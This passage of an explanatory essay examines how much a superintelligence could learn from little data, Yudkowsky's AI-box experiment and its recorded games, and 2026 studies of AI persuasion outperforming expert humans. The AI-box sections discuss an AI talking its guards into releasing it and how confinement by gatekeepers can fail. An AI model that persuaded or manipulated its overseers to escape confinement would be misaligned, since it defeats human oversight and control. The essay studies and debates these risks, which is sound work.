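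For a picture of the limit itself, he turns to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of learning that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. The hypotheses are all the programs that a computer could run. A program that is *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so each extra bit of length halves its weight. As data arrive, the learner throws out every program whose output disagrees with them. The weight behind a string of data *x* is

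$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,\text{ outputs }\, x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum includes every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. To predict the next bit, the learner compares the weight behind *x* followed by 1 with the weight behind *x* followed by 0.

Suppose the data so far are forty digits alternating between 0 and 1, starting with 0. One program writes "01" over and over. Another writes those forty digits and then only zeros. If the second program is 30 bits longer, it starts with about a billionth of the first one's weight, so the learner will expect the pattern to continue.

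If a learner using this method always bets on the heavier side, each wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated, and it started with a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so the learner can make at most *n* mistakes, however long the data go on. If everything needed to generate the data fits into 10,000 bits, the learner will make at most 10,000 mistakes.

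Nobody can build such a learner. It would have to know what every program does, and no general method can always detect in advance whether a program will run forever without producing anything. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come remotely close to the limit.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The most disputed sentence in the story concerns general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the effect of matter curving space and time. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not prefer this hypothesis to Newton's theory. He added that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

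It takes three frames to show that the apple's speed is changing, because two positions give only a speed. At 30 frames a second, a freely falling apple moves about 1.1 centimetres farther between the second and third frames than between the first and second.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long rebuttal in 2023. He grants that from two pictures in which the apple has turned slightly, the superintelligence could notice that points near the middle have moved more than points near the edge, and that patterns have vanished on one side and appeared on the other. It could then guess that the pictures show a solid, three-dimensional object. But the gains from more frames soon shrink. Once the first 20 frames have made constant acceleration very likely, frame 21 adds almost nothing. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens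 cap on records no more than a cheap one.

More importantly, the video contains almost no sign of what Newton's theory says, which is that masses attract each other. If two apples fall side by side, both accelerate downwards and neither visibly moves towards the other. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the attraction is

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

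and each apple accelerates at

$$a = \frac{F}{m} = \frac{2.7 \times 10^{-12}}{0.1} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-11} \text{ m/s}^2$$

titotal's figure for the acceleration is less than a tenth of this, apparently because he forgot to divide by the mass. Left alone in a vacuum, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, where he has five days, and in ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, where he has a tenth of one. His point survives the correction easily. If a webcam's view is a metre wide, one pixel covers about half a millimetre, which is some 400,000 times as far. In the fifteenth of a second that three frames span, each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

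By his estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, seven billion times the gravitational pull between two apples. Averaging over a huge number of videos wouldn't reliably remove the effect of wind, because two apples close together can change the flow of air in a way that draws them towards each other. A mind that had never heard of wind couldn't tell that pull from gravity. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built setup to measure the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s. The large balls weighed about 160 kilograms each, and he hung the small ones from a wire inside a closed case to keep out draughts.

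Then there are the rival theories. Perhaps the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or the camera is on a spaceship that is speeding up, or things simply accelerate unless something stops them. The idea that masses attract each other requires an object out of view that is some 10<sup>25</sup> times as heavy as the apple. And if masses do attract, the force might fall with the square of the distance or with the cube. To find out, one has to compare gravity at different distances, and it is only about three parts in ten million weaker at the top of a metre-high picture than at the bottom. (One reader answered that the square is the natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly covers an area that grows with the square of the distance.)

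General relativity is even harder to detect, since it changes an apple's fall by at most about one part in a billion. The best early evidence came from Mercury, whose orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers needed many decades of telescope observations to establish this. (titotal gives 38 arcseconds, an early estimate.)

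### Considering a theory and having reason to believe it

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames of the apple, and give general relativity a decently high one after a frame each of apple and grass. That is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. A theory can be under consideration without being likely, and how much the claim says depends on how unlikely a theory may be and still count. Solomonoff's ideal learner considers every theory that fits the data, including absurd ones, so on the weakest reading the claim is true but almost empty.

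titotal's own list of rival explanations suggests a better defence. He points out that a falling apple looks the same whether gravity pulls it down or a spaceship speeds up around it. Einstein started from that observation. In 1907 he had what he later called his happiest thought, that acceleration mimics gravity. Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had hardly any data pointing to a new theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that things fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Most of the evidence for general relativity came after the theory.

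So it was possible to think of general relativity without measuring anything that only general relativity could explain. Einstein spent eight years on the theory, much of that time on mathematics. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but discarded them by mistake, which delayed the theory by two years. A mind a thousand times as fast might have lost less than a day. But Einstein also had Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, experiments on the speed of light, and three centuries of measurements of falling and orbiting bodies, none of which the webcam provides.

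To get from considering a theory to believing it, the superintelligence needs data on which the theories disagree. For two theories *A* and *B* and data *D*,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

If two theories predict the same pixels, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. Suppose "things accelerate downwards" takes 100 bits to write as a program and general relativity takes 1,000. General relativity then starts with 2<sup>−900</sup> times the weight of the simpler theory, and a million frames of falling apples won't change that ratio.

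Yudkowsky's defenders object to this comparison because a full hypothesis has to produce the entire video, including its colours, shadows and grass. "Things accelerate downwards" predicts how the apple moves but doesn't explain why there is an apple. One reader guessed that the equations of general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images hold megabytes. If short laws of physics could generate the sun, the plants and the camera, they would shorten the description of the video by many times their own length.

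Another reader replied that most of the program's length would go to describing the camera. A program that starts from the laws of a universe also has to specify where in that universe the camera is, which way it points and how it turns light into numbers. On this view, the ideal learner would probably prefer more complicated laws that allowed a shorter description of the camera. The first reader thought a megabyte might be enough for all of it. Nobody has done the calculation, and I don't see how anyone could do it now, because it would mean finding the shortest program that outputs a particular video.

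titotal had one more surprise for his readers. The pictures of an apple and some grass that he had asked them to study were computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that concluded from them that space is curved would have been wrong about the world that produced its data, or right only by way of the artists who had seen real apples.

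The ideal learner could escape many of these objections by simulating every simple universe and searching for one that contains the video. This takes unlimited computing power, and a superintelligence would have a finite amount. A superintelligence that was good at mathematics could plausibly write down the equations of general relativity in its first hours, along with a great many other theories, but it couldn't learn from three frames which of them was true.

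### Models that have never read Einstein

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind that people could run. He suggested training a language model only on what was known by 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. This task is far easier than the one in the webcam example, since the model gets all of nineteenth-century physics. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) proposed the same approach for scientific breakthroughs in general.

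Early attempts have mostly failed. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. He described experiments to it, such as light knocking electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually just imitated the language of old physics books.

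According to Hla's notes on one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the original model was trained on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words). He then rewarded it for explaining why nineteenth-century physics failed to account for particular observations. This version scored 0.58 on his physics test, and a later one did better. But Hla knew which observations had turned out to matter, which Einstein had to decide for himself.

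It is also difficult to keep text written after the cutoff date out of the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a much larger model trained on text from before 1931, a cutoff too late for a test of relativity. The model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because libraries and scanning projects get dates wrong. It was trained on 260 billion tokens, according to Willison's (2026) note on the release, also titled *Introducing talkie*. At about four characters a token, this is some 500,000 times as much data as the first four pictures in Yudkowsky's story.

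Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) tested a small model trained on Earth-centred astronomy. The model sometimes produced fragments about a moving Earth but showed no sign that it could reason its way to a Sun-centred system. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained small models on arithmetic without the number zero, then gave them problems that needed it. The models had difficulty with these, though those first trained on ordinary language did better. Both experiments used models far weaker than the best of 2026, so they provide little evidence about what a larger model could do.

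A test of a 20-billion-parameter model in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests how easily memory can be mistaken for insight. The model had to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein's account of moving bodies did and Lorentz's did not. Three of the five episodes were historical, and the researchers made up the other two. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

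| What the model saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Episodes with their real names | 87% |
| Names disguised, statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data kept | 48% |
| Names disguised, statistics removed | 53% |

Relativity was the exception. The model got it right every time, even in disguise, because it recognised the formula.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes how researchers at the two universities trained a model to predict orbits and then checked whether it had learned the law behind them. The model had plenty of data and predicted well, but it hadn't learned the law. 张 reports that it came up with a different law of gravity for each planetary system, all of them wrong. This is nearly the reverse of the story, in which people work out one correct law from very little data.

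Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks such failures are built in. He says language models can generalise from many examples and derive consequences from premises, but can't jump to new premises unless errors in the data prompt them to. He allows that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. He calls models "structurally incapable" of the jump itself, which seems too strong given that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős later that year, in May 2026. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers on the orbit study, called this a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the literature.

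Yudkowsky's argument should work best in mathematics, because a proof needs no measurements. The success there supports his view that people leave a lot undiscovered in what they already know, but we can't infer from it how much physics could be discovered the same way.

### Experiments as the slow part

Even in Frost's version of the story, the laboratory work takes longer than the thinking. The people do a million years of thinking in three alien hours, then have to wait three alien days for work in the aliens' laboratories.

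The same arithmetic applies to any project that mixes thinking with waiting. If waiting takes up a share *w* of the time, and the thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for cells to grow, patients to respond or parts to arrive. Thinking either a hundred or a billion times as fast would make the project only about 2.5 times as fast. To finish much sooner than that, a more capable mind would have to reduce the waiting, either by needing fewer experiments or by choosing better ones.

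AI has already made some experiments unnecessary. Kohli (2026), an essay on research at Google DeepMind, cites AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and GNoME, which predicts stable materials. Biologists used to spend months or years finding a single protein's shape. But AlphaFold extended the results of earlier experiments, learning from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out in the previous half-century. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, think this is typical. They say AI predicts extremely well where data are plentiful, whereas new fundamental physics has often begun where data are sparse or people have misunderstood them. Their table of discoveries has a question mark where new mathematical frameworks found by AI would go.

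Even a model that proposes good ideas produces false ones along with them, and there is a mathematical reason for this. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, consider statements that a model has never seen and that its data make plausible without settling. If a fraction *γ* of the ones it proposes are true, then

$$\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{plausible falsehoods}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

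At *γ* = 0.5 there is one falsehood for each discovery, and at *γ* = 0.1 there are nine. The researchers also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA. Models made more correct proposals when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once, a sign that the field had much left to discover.

A better mind would raise *γ*, but only as far as the data allow. True and false proposals may look equally good from inside the model, so someone has to go and check. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) makes the same point about physics, where AI now solves very hard problems but theories still need experimental confirmation.

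Simulation can replace some of the checking if the underlying laws are known. Chemists know the laws that govern molecules very well, but applying them exactly can take too much computation. An exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles with two states each takes 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Approximations work for many molecules, and quantum computers may handle more. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that some systems allow no shortcut, so the only way to learn what their rules produce is to run them step by step. For those systems, a real experiment may take fewer resources than any simulation.

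The story's people also seem to learn too much here. They infer from pictures of creatures moving objects about that the creatures evolved asexually. One of Frost's readers found that ridiculous, because countless kinds of biology could produce a creature that touches a rock with a tentacle. The laws of the aliens' universe might be short enough to work out from pictures, but their evolutionary history would contain billions of accidents, and the pictures hold too little information to reveal most of them.

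Choosing better experiments is probably the more promising route for a very able mind. Suppose a million hypotheses are equally likely and one is true. Testing them one at a time takes about half a million tests on average, but someone who can always devise a test that splits the remaining hypotheses in half needs only twenty. If such tests exist, that advantage comes from intelligence alone. But if each test takes three months and depends on the result of the last, the twenty tests still take five years.

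## The AI-box experiment: persuasion by text alone

An AI that only needed to persuade its guard could start at once, without waiting for laboratory results. In the early 2000s, people regularly told Yudkowsky that developers could make a dangerous AI harmless by running it on sealed hardware whose only link to the world was a text channel to its programmers. He answered that a smarter-than-human AI would persuade the programmers to let it out. The people he was arguing with usually replied that they could always say no, and that they couldn't imagine anything an AI could say to change their minds.

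Yudkowsky thought this reply showed only the limits of their imagination. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he wrote that if someone can't think of an argument that would convince them, their brain has searched for one and not found it yet, which "doesn't mean they can't be convinced". So he proposed the AI-box experiment, in which he would play the AI and the other person would play the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. If he was still confined at the end, he would pay the gatekeeper $10.

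### The rules

The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and a minimum of two hours. After the second, Yudkowsky published a fuller protocol, which later players have mostly followed with small changes:

- The players communicate only by text. The gatekeeper must keep talking for at least two hours, and the game goes on after that if the gatekeeper is willing.
- The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not use real bribes or threats.
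- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing "You are out" doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason, and may drop out of character to do it.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without asking friends, and has the last word in any dispute about the rules.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree to.

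The AI player also controls much of the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players then treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what the gatekeeper finds.

In other respects the rules make winning harder for the AI player than escaping would be for a real AI. Accepting a blueprint for a microscopic factory would probably let a real AI take over the world, but a gatekeeper who does so doesn't lose the game. In one later game the gatekeeper agreed to release nanobots designed by the AI into the atmosphere, and the AI player still lost.

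When Yudkowsky announced the protocol on a mailing list, one member objected that the AI player could simply lie about following it. Yudkowsky's *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) explains that a win counts only if the gatekeeper announces it, so the AI player can't gain by cheating unless the gatekeeper goes along. Another member wanted to try the game with his role-playing group. Yudkowsky asked him to report it separately, because role-players want both sides to have a fair chance. The experiment didn't need to be fair in that way, since an AI player with no hope of winning would also have answered the question of whether text alone could persuade the gatekeeper.

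### Who let the AI out

Yudkowsky won twice in 2002, as he announced in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002). Nathan Russell let him out in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did in July, with $20 at stake. Yudkowsky reported that McFadzean's game lasted about four hours, so McFadzean kept talking for some two hours after he was free to leave.

People then began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped, saying "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose". The gatekeeper who had released him confirmed the result and said he had intended to be indifferent to the money.

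The most active player after Yudkowsky was Tuxedage, a member of the online forum LessWrong. He played the AI in January 2013 and lost. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that he played twice more that September, winning once as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and once as the AI against SoundLogic. A third person read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that both players had kept to the rules.

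Many people then asked to play him, and he took the two highest bidders. Each paid $300 to play, and the stakes were $750 if he won. According to Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, he lost both games. One gatekeeper was Alexei, who had publicly complained that "It's not that hard to say no!" The other stayed anonymous, but Alexei read the log and confirmed that the game took place.

*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes the only win with a published log. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes. The agreed deadline had passed two minutes earlier, so by that measure pinkgothic had already lost, but Tarwedge hadn't looked at the clock, and the usual rules allow a release in overtime. Part of the log is reconstructed from memory because Tarwedge's computer restarted during the game.

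*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) is a software engineer's account of losing to a housemate, Ra, in early 2024 after about four hours, with no money at stake. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, Double describes another game without money, in which the AI player gave up with a witness present.

| AI player | Games as the AI | Times the gatekeeper released the AI |
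|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 4 | 1 |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | 1 | 0 |
| pinkgothic, 2015 | 1 | 1 |
| Ra, 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 1 | 0 |

This makes six releases in thirteen games, but the true success rate is almost certainly lower. Tuxedage, who had looked for other AI wins, called them "definitely the exception rather than the norm". Several commenters on Datawitch's account said they had once won as gatekeeper, and at least one had never reported it because the result seemed predictable.

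DaemonicSigil, the gatekeeper in Double's game, guessed that Double's approach would work on 15% of LessWrong's members. Someone with a 15% chance of winning each game would have about a 68% chance of winning at least once in seven games. If players report their wins but not their losses, a mediocre persuader can look like a very good one.

Yudkowsky's own results are less open to this suspicion, since he volunteered his two losses. If each gatekeeper had only a 1% chance of giving in, the probability of his winning three or more of the five games would be about 1 in 100,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, if the reports are honest. But five games are too few to estimate his success rate precisely, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%.

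### From a human player to a superintelligence

Supporters of the experiment draw a conclusion from it in three steps:

1. Some people who were sure they would refuse gave in to a human.
2. A superintelligence would be more persuasive than a human.
3. So being sure that you would refuse a superintelligence is a poor reason to think you would.

The evidence for the first step is reasonably good. Four gatekeepers recorded beforehand how likely they were to lose. Alexei said 2%, the anonymous gatekeeper less than 1%, Tarwedge 0%, and Datawitch thought losing was impossible. Two of the four lost. The persuaders misjudged their chances too, since Tuxedage gave himself 90% against Alexei and 85% against the anonymous gatekeeper. (His 90% dates from before Alexei got the rules changed so that the gatekeeper, and not the AI player, decided what happened in the simulated world.)

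Some people suspect that the gatekeepers colluded with the AI players, perhaps to make others take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky's losses count against this, because someone who could arrange wins is unlikely to have chosen to lose with thousands of dollars at stake. The possibility that some gatekeepers were honest but half-hearted is harder to dismiss. Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list in 2002, wondered what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they had wanted to keep the AI confined. He suggested that gatekeepers answer such questions publicly before the game, and Yudkowsky added the suggestion to his page.

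Every gatekeeper also knew that no AI would really escape. Someone who says "I'd never release a dangerous AI" and then releases a housemate playing one in a game hasn't clearly broken their word. The results partly fit this worry. In the five games above known to have had hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake, only one gatekeeper gave in, and he had tried not to care about the money. Yudkowsky's five games alone are too few to show whether money mattered. Even if it made no difference, three wins placed at random among them would include both small-stakes games 30% of the time.

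A gatekeeper guarding a real AI would have far more to fear than losing $5,000, but the AI could also offer far more, such as a medicine that works. Because the experiment bans real inducements, it leaves out much of what would tempt a real gatekeeper to release the AI.

The second step is plausible, but a superintelligence could be better at persuasion without being much better. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is a low ceiling on persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, the best human manipulators may already be close to it. Controlled trials of AI persuasion are better evidence on this than the role-plays. The AI's advantage also depends on what it knows. Datawitch points out that a real AI could have read every chat log in which its guard had confided in a friend, which would give it roughly the knowledge Ra had from living in the same house as the guard. Developers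 serious about confinement could keep such logs away from it.

A human's failure is much weaker evidence than a human's success, because a superintelligence might succeed where a person had failed. But if a release counts for the argument, a refusal has to count against it at least a little. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a superintelligence could talk its way past them. They give a human player a 5% chance of doing so, and would be 99% sure after losing. Then, after winning, they should be

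$$\frac{0.90 - 0.05 \times 0.99}{0.95} \approx 0.895$$

or about 89.5% sure, which is slightly less than before.

The two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage came away more convinced that a confined AI would beat them. Alexei raised his estimate of the probability from 99% to at least 99.9%, and the anonymous gatekeeper raised his from 50% to over 80%. Raising their estimates after a win can be reasonable, because both had expected to win easily and said they had come close to losing. But nobody else can judge how close they came without the logs.

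### "I can't imagine it" and "I can always say no"

The experiment most undermines the confidence of people who expect to refuse because they can't imagine a convincing argument. Being unable to imagine one is nearly worthless as evidence. Anyone who could think of an argument strong enough to change their mind would already have changed it, so people who could be persuaded and people who couldn't will both say that they can't imagine one. Even though Alexei won, he called trying to imagine such an argument "a terrible method" of estimating how likely he was to be persuaded.

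Other people are confident because they plan to say no whatever they hear, which the rules allow. One reader of Datawitch's account offered to play gatekeeper on these terms and stake $10,000 against $1,000. An AI player should accept that bet if they think they have more than a 9% chance of winning, but he predicted that nobody would. Datawitch had also planned to refuse stubbornly if necessary and gave in anyway, so a plan like this can fail over four hours of conversation. But the people offering such bets may be better at keeping to it.

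A flat refusal is easier in the game than it would be for AI developers. Yudkowsky set out to refute the proposal to keep an AI confined until it convinced people that it was safe. A guard who ignores every argument can't carry out that plan, because somebody eventually has to listen and decide. Another reader of Datawitch's account saw a modern version of this problem at AI companies, where employees read a model's output before approving its release, and many would probably say that nobody could talk them into approving the wrong one.

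### What the game makes easier and harder

The rule that the gatekeeper must keep talking is the most artificial one. A reader of Double's account objected that a real gatekeeper could turn away from an unpleasant AI and ask someone to shut it down, and Double agreed. Even pinkgothic thought Tarwedge would make a great gatekeeper in real life, with time to step away, breathe and consult other people. But Datawitch had to hold out for only one evening, whereas a real guard might face the AI for eight hours every working day.

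Prisons are a rough comparison, as one of Datawitch's readers suggested. Prisoners talk to guards constantly, have strong reasons to leave, and hardly ever get out by persuasion. In 2015, however, two murderers persuaded an employee of a New York State prison to smuggle in tools, which they used to escape. This suggests that human persuasion rarely defeats guards who have a lot to lose, but sometimes will, given enough guards and enough years.

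Requiring several gatekeepers to agree would make release harder. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one person, and its chances with different people are independent. If five people must all agree, its chance of release is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. If any one of the five can release it alone, the chance is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. The chances wouldn't be independent in practice, because an argument that worked on one person would probably work on similar people, and those already persuaded could help persuade the rest. Yudkowsky listed games with a committee among the variants others might try, but said he didn't have time to run them himself.

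Defenders of the experiment stress how much the rules favour the gatekeeper. The AI player has ordinary human intelligence and can't win by trickery, while the gatekeeper can be as illogical as they like. Datawitch considers even an occasional win under these conditions at least weak evidence about a superintelligence. However, the AI player controls the story, which is an advantage a confined AI would lack, because engineers could test its supposed cure and find that it didn't work.

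Most of the gatekeepers also came from a small online community whose members pride themselves on taking arguments seriously. Yudkowsky said he would play only against people who advocated confining AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. They were the right people for testing the belief that a gatekeeper can't be persuaded, but they may be easier to persuade by argument than an ordinary security guard.

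### Why the transcripts are secret

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because he didn't want people to read them and say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." An argument that works on one gatekeeper may depend on that person's weaknesses, and someone else might fall for a different argument. Datawitch gives the more ordinary reason that people speak less freely if they expect strangers to read what they say.

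When pinkgothic published the 2015 log, with Tarwedge's consent, readers reacted much as Yudkowsky had predicted. One wrote that they would "never do what the Gatekeeper did here" if they were worried about the AI's intentions, but still came away convinced that somebody would release a real AI. Another found the result hard to believe but accepted that the game was genuine, though they had never believed the secret games were. Before publication, a neutral reviewer had found a flaw in the setup. The players had agreed that competent engineers built the AI, which may have made Tarwedge more trusting. The reviewer still counted the game as a win.

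Publication therefore seems to have helped the argument more than it hurt it, at least that time. One of Datawitch's readers proposed a sensible compromise for players who want privacy, in which a trusted third person reads the log and answers only a few questions about it, such as whether the AI player used a real bribe.

### How much anecdotes can establish

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his page, but anecdotes are enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Tarwedge gave the AI player no chance and Datawitch thought losing was impossible, so a single loss was enough to prove each wrong, even if they are untypical. Some people evidently misjudge how well they can resist persuasion.

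The games don't show how common that mistake is, or how far a persuader can push someone who has a lot to lose. On reflection, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to release Tuxedage, and a gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out still supports confining AI where it makes sense. The persuasion did not last, although a real AI would need only a few seconds' lapse to get out. Measuring how often people give in would require choosing gatekeepers at random, giving them a strong reason to refuse, and reporting every game.

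## How persuasive AI systems have proved to be

Nobody has run that experiment with a real AI. But researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to talk with AI systems about less dramatic matters, such as pension policy or a gift to charity, and measured how far the conversations changed what they thought or did. People often use the results to support one of three claims:

1. AI is more persuasive than an average person.
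2. AI is more persuasive than the best human persuaders.
3. AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

There is now good evidence that AI is more persuasive than both average people and experts in written conversations. The thought experiments depend on a stronger claim, that an AI could persuade almost anyone, because the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment has decided in advance to refuse. Even the best persuader in the world could fail with most people who have a firm reason to say no.

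### AI against expert persuaders

The most thorough comparison is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), released in June and revised in November. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human, without knowing which, and rated the policy again. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers compared everyone else's ratings with that group's.

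The human persuaders included 132 random members of the public and 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 19 were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and 56 were elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performer in each expert group won £1,000.

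| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

The AI was more persuasive than even the best individual humans, not just the human average. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people, the highest was 9.9 points.

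Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their old conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by so little that chance could explain it.

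The rules may have put the humans at a disadvantage. To keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. The conversations were also typed, whereas canvassers usually talk to people face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues say the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. So AI has passed the second level in typed conversations between strangers, but it is less clear how it would do against someone's doctor or brother.

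### More information, faster

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI began almost at once and wrote 294 words. To test whether speed and length mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to about 51 words and 92 seconds a reply. Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

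Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. People who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

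A logarithmic relationship has diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 points, or 2.6 points for each doubling of the number of claims. If that rate continued, an AI would need more than half a million claims to move people by 50 points on average.

Reading speed sets a much nearer limit. Seven replies of 294 words in 14 minutes come to about 150 words a minute. Adults typically read about 240, and the participants also had to write their own replies. A more able AI therefore couldn't gain much by writing even more. It would have to make each word more persuasive, as happens in the stories. The tie suggests that the AI systems in these experiments were no more persuasive per word than a well-prepared debater.

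The AI's claims may even have been worse than the debaters'. The coaching figures imply that the debaters ended up making about five claims per conversation, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made 12. Either the debaters chose their claims better or they also persuaded people in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The firm's team had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. In the June version of the results, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The revised figures are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was about three times as large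 as the canvassers'.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion on 14,779 people and found that it could raise the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions. Information changed people's attitudes, but they saw no sign that it also drove their actions. We therefore can't infer from a shift in opinion how likely an AI would be to get someone to do something, such as release it.

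### Why other studies found no advantage

In December 2025, six months before those results came out, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, had found no average difference between AI and humans. They combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. To put different scales on a common footing they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

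$$g = \frac{\text{average effect of AI} - \text{average effect of humans}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

where the standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. The result was *g* = 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a lead of half a point for AI, with an interval from about −1.2 to 2.3. On the same assumption, the AI's lead of 8.2 points over members of the public in the 2026 experiments would be a *g* of 0.33.

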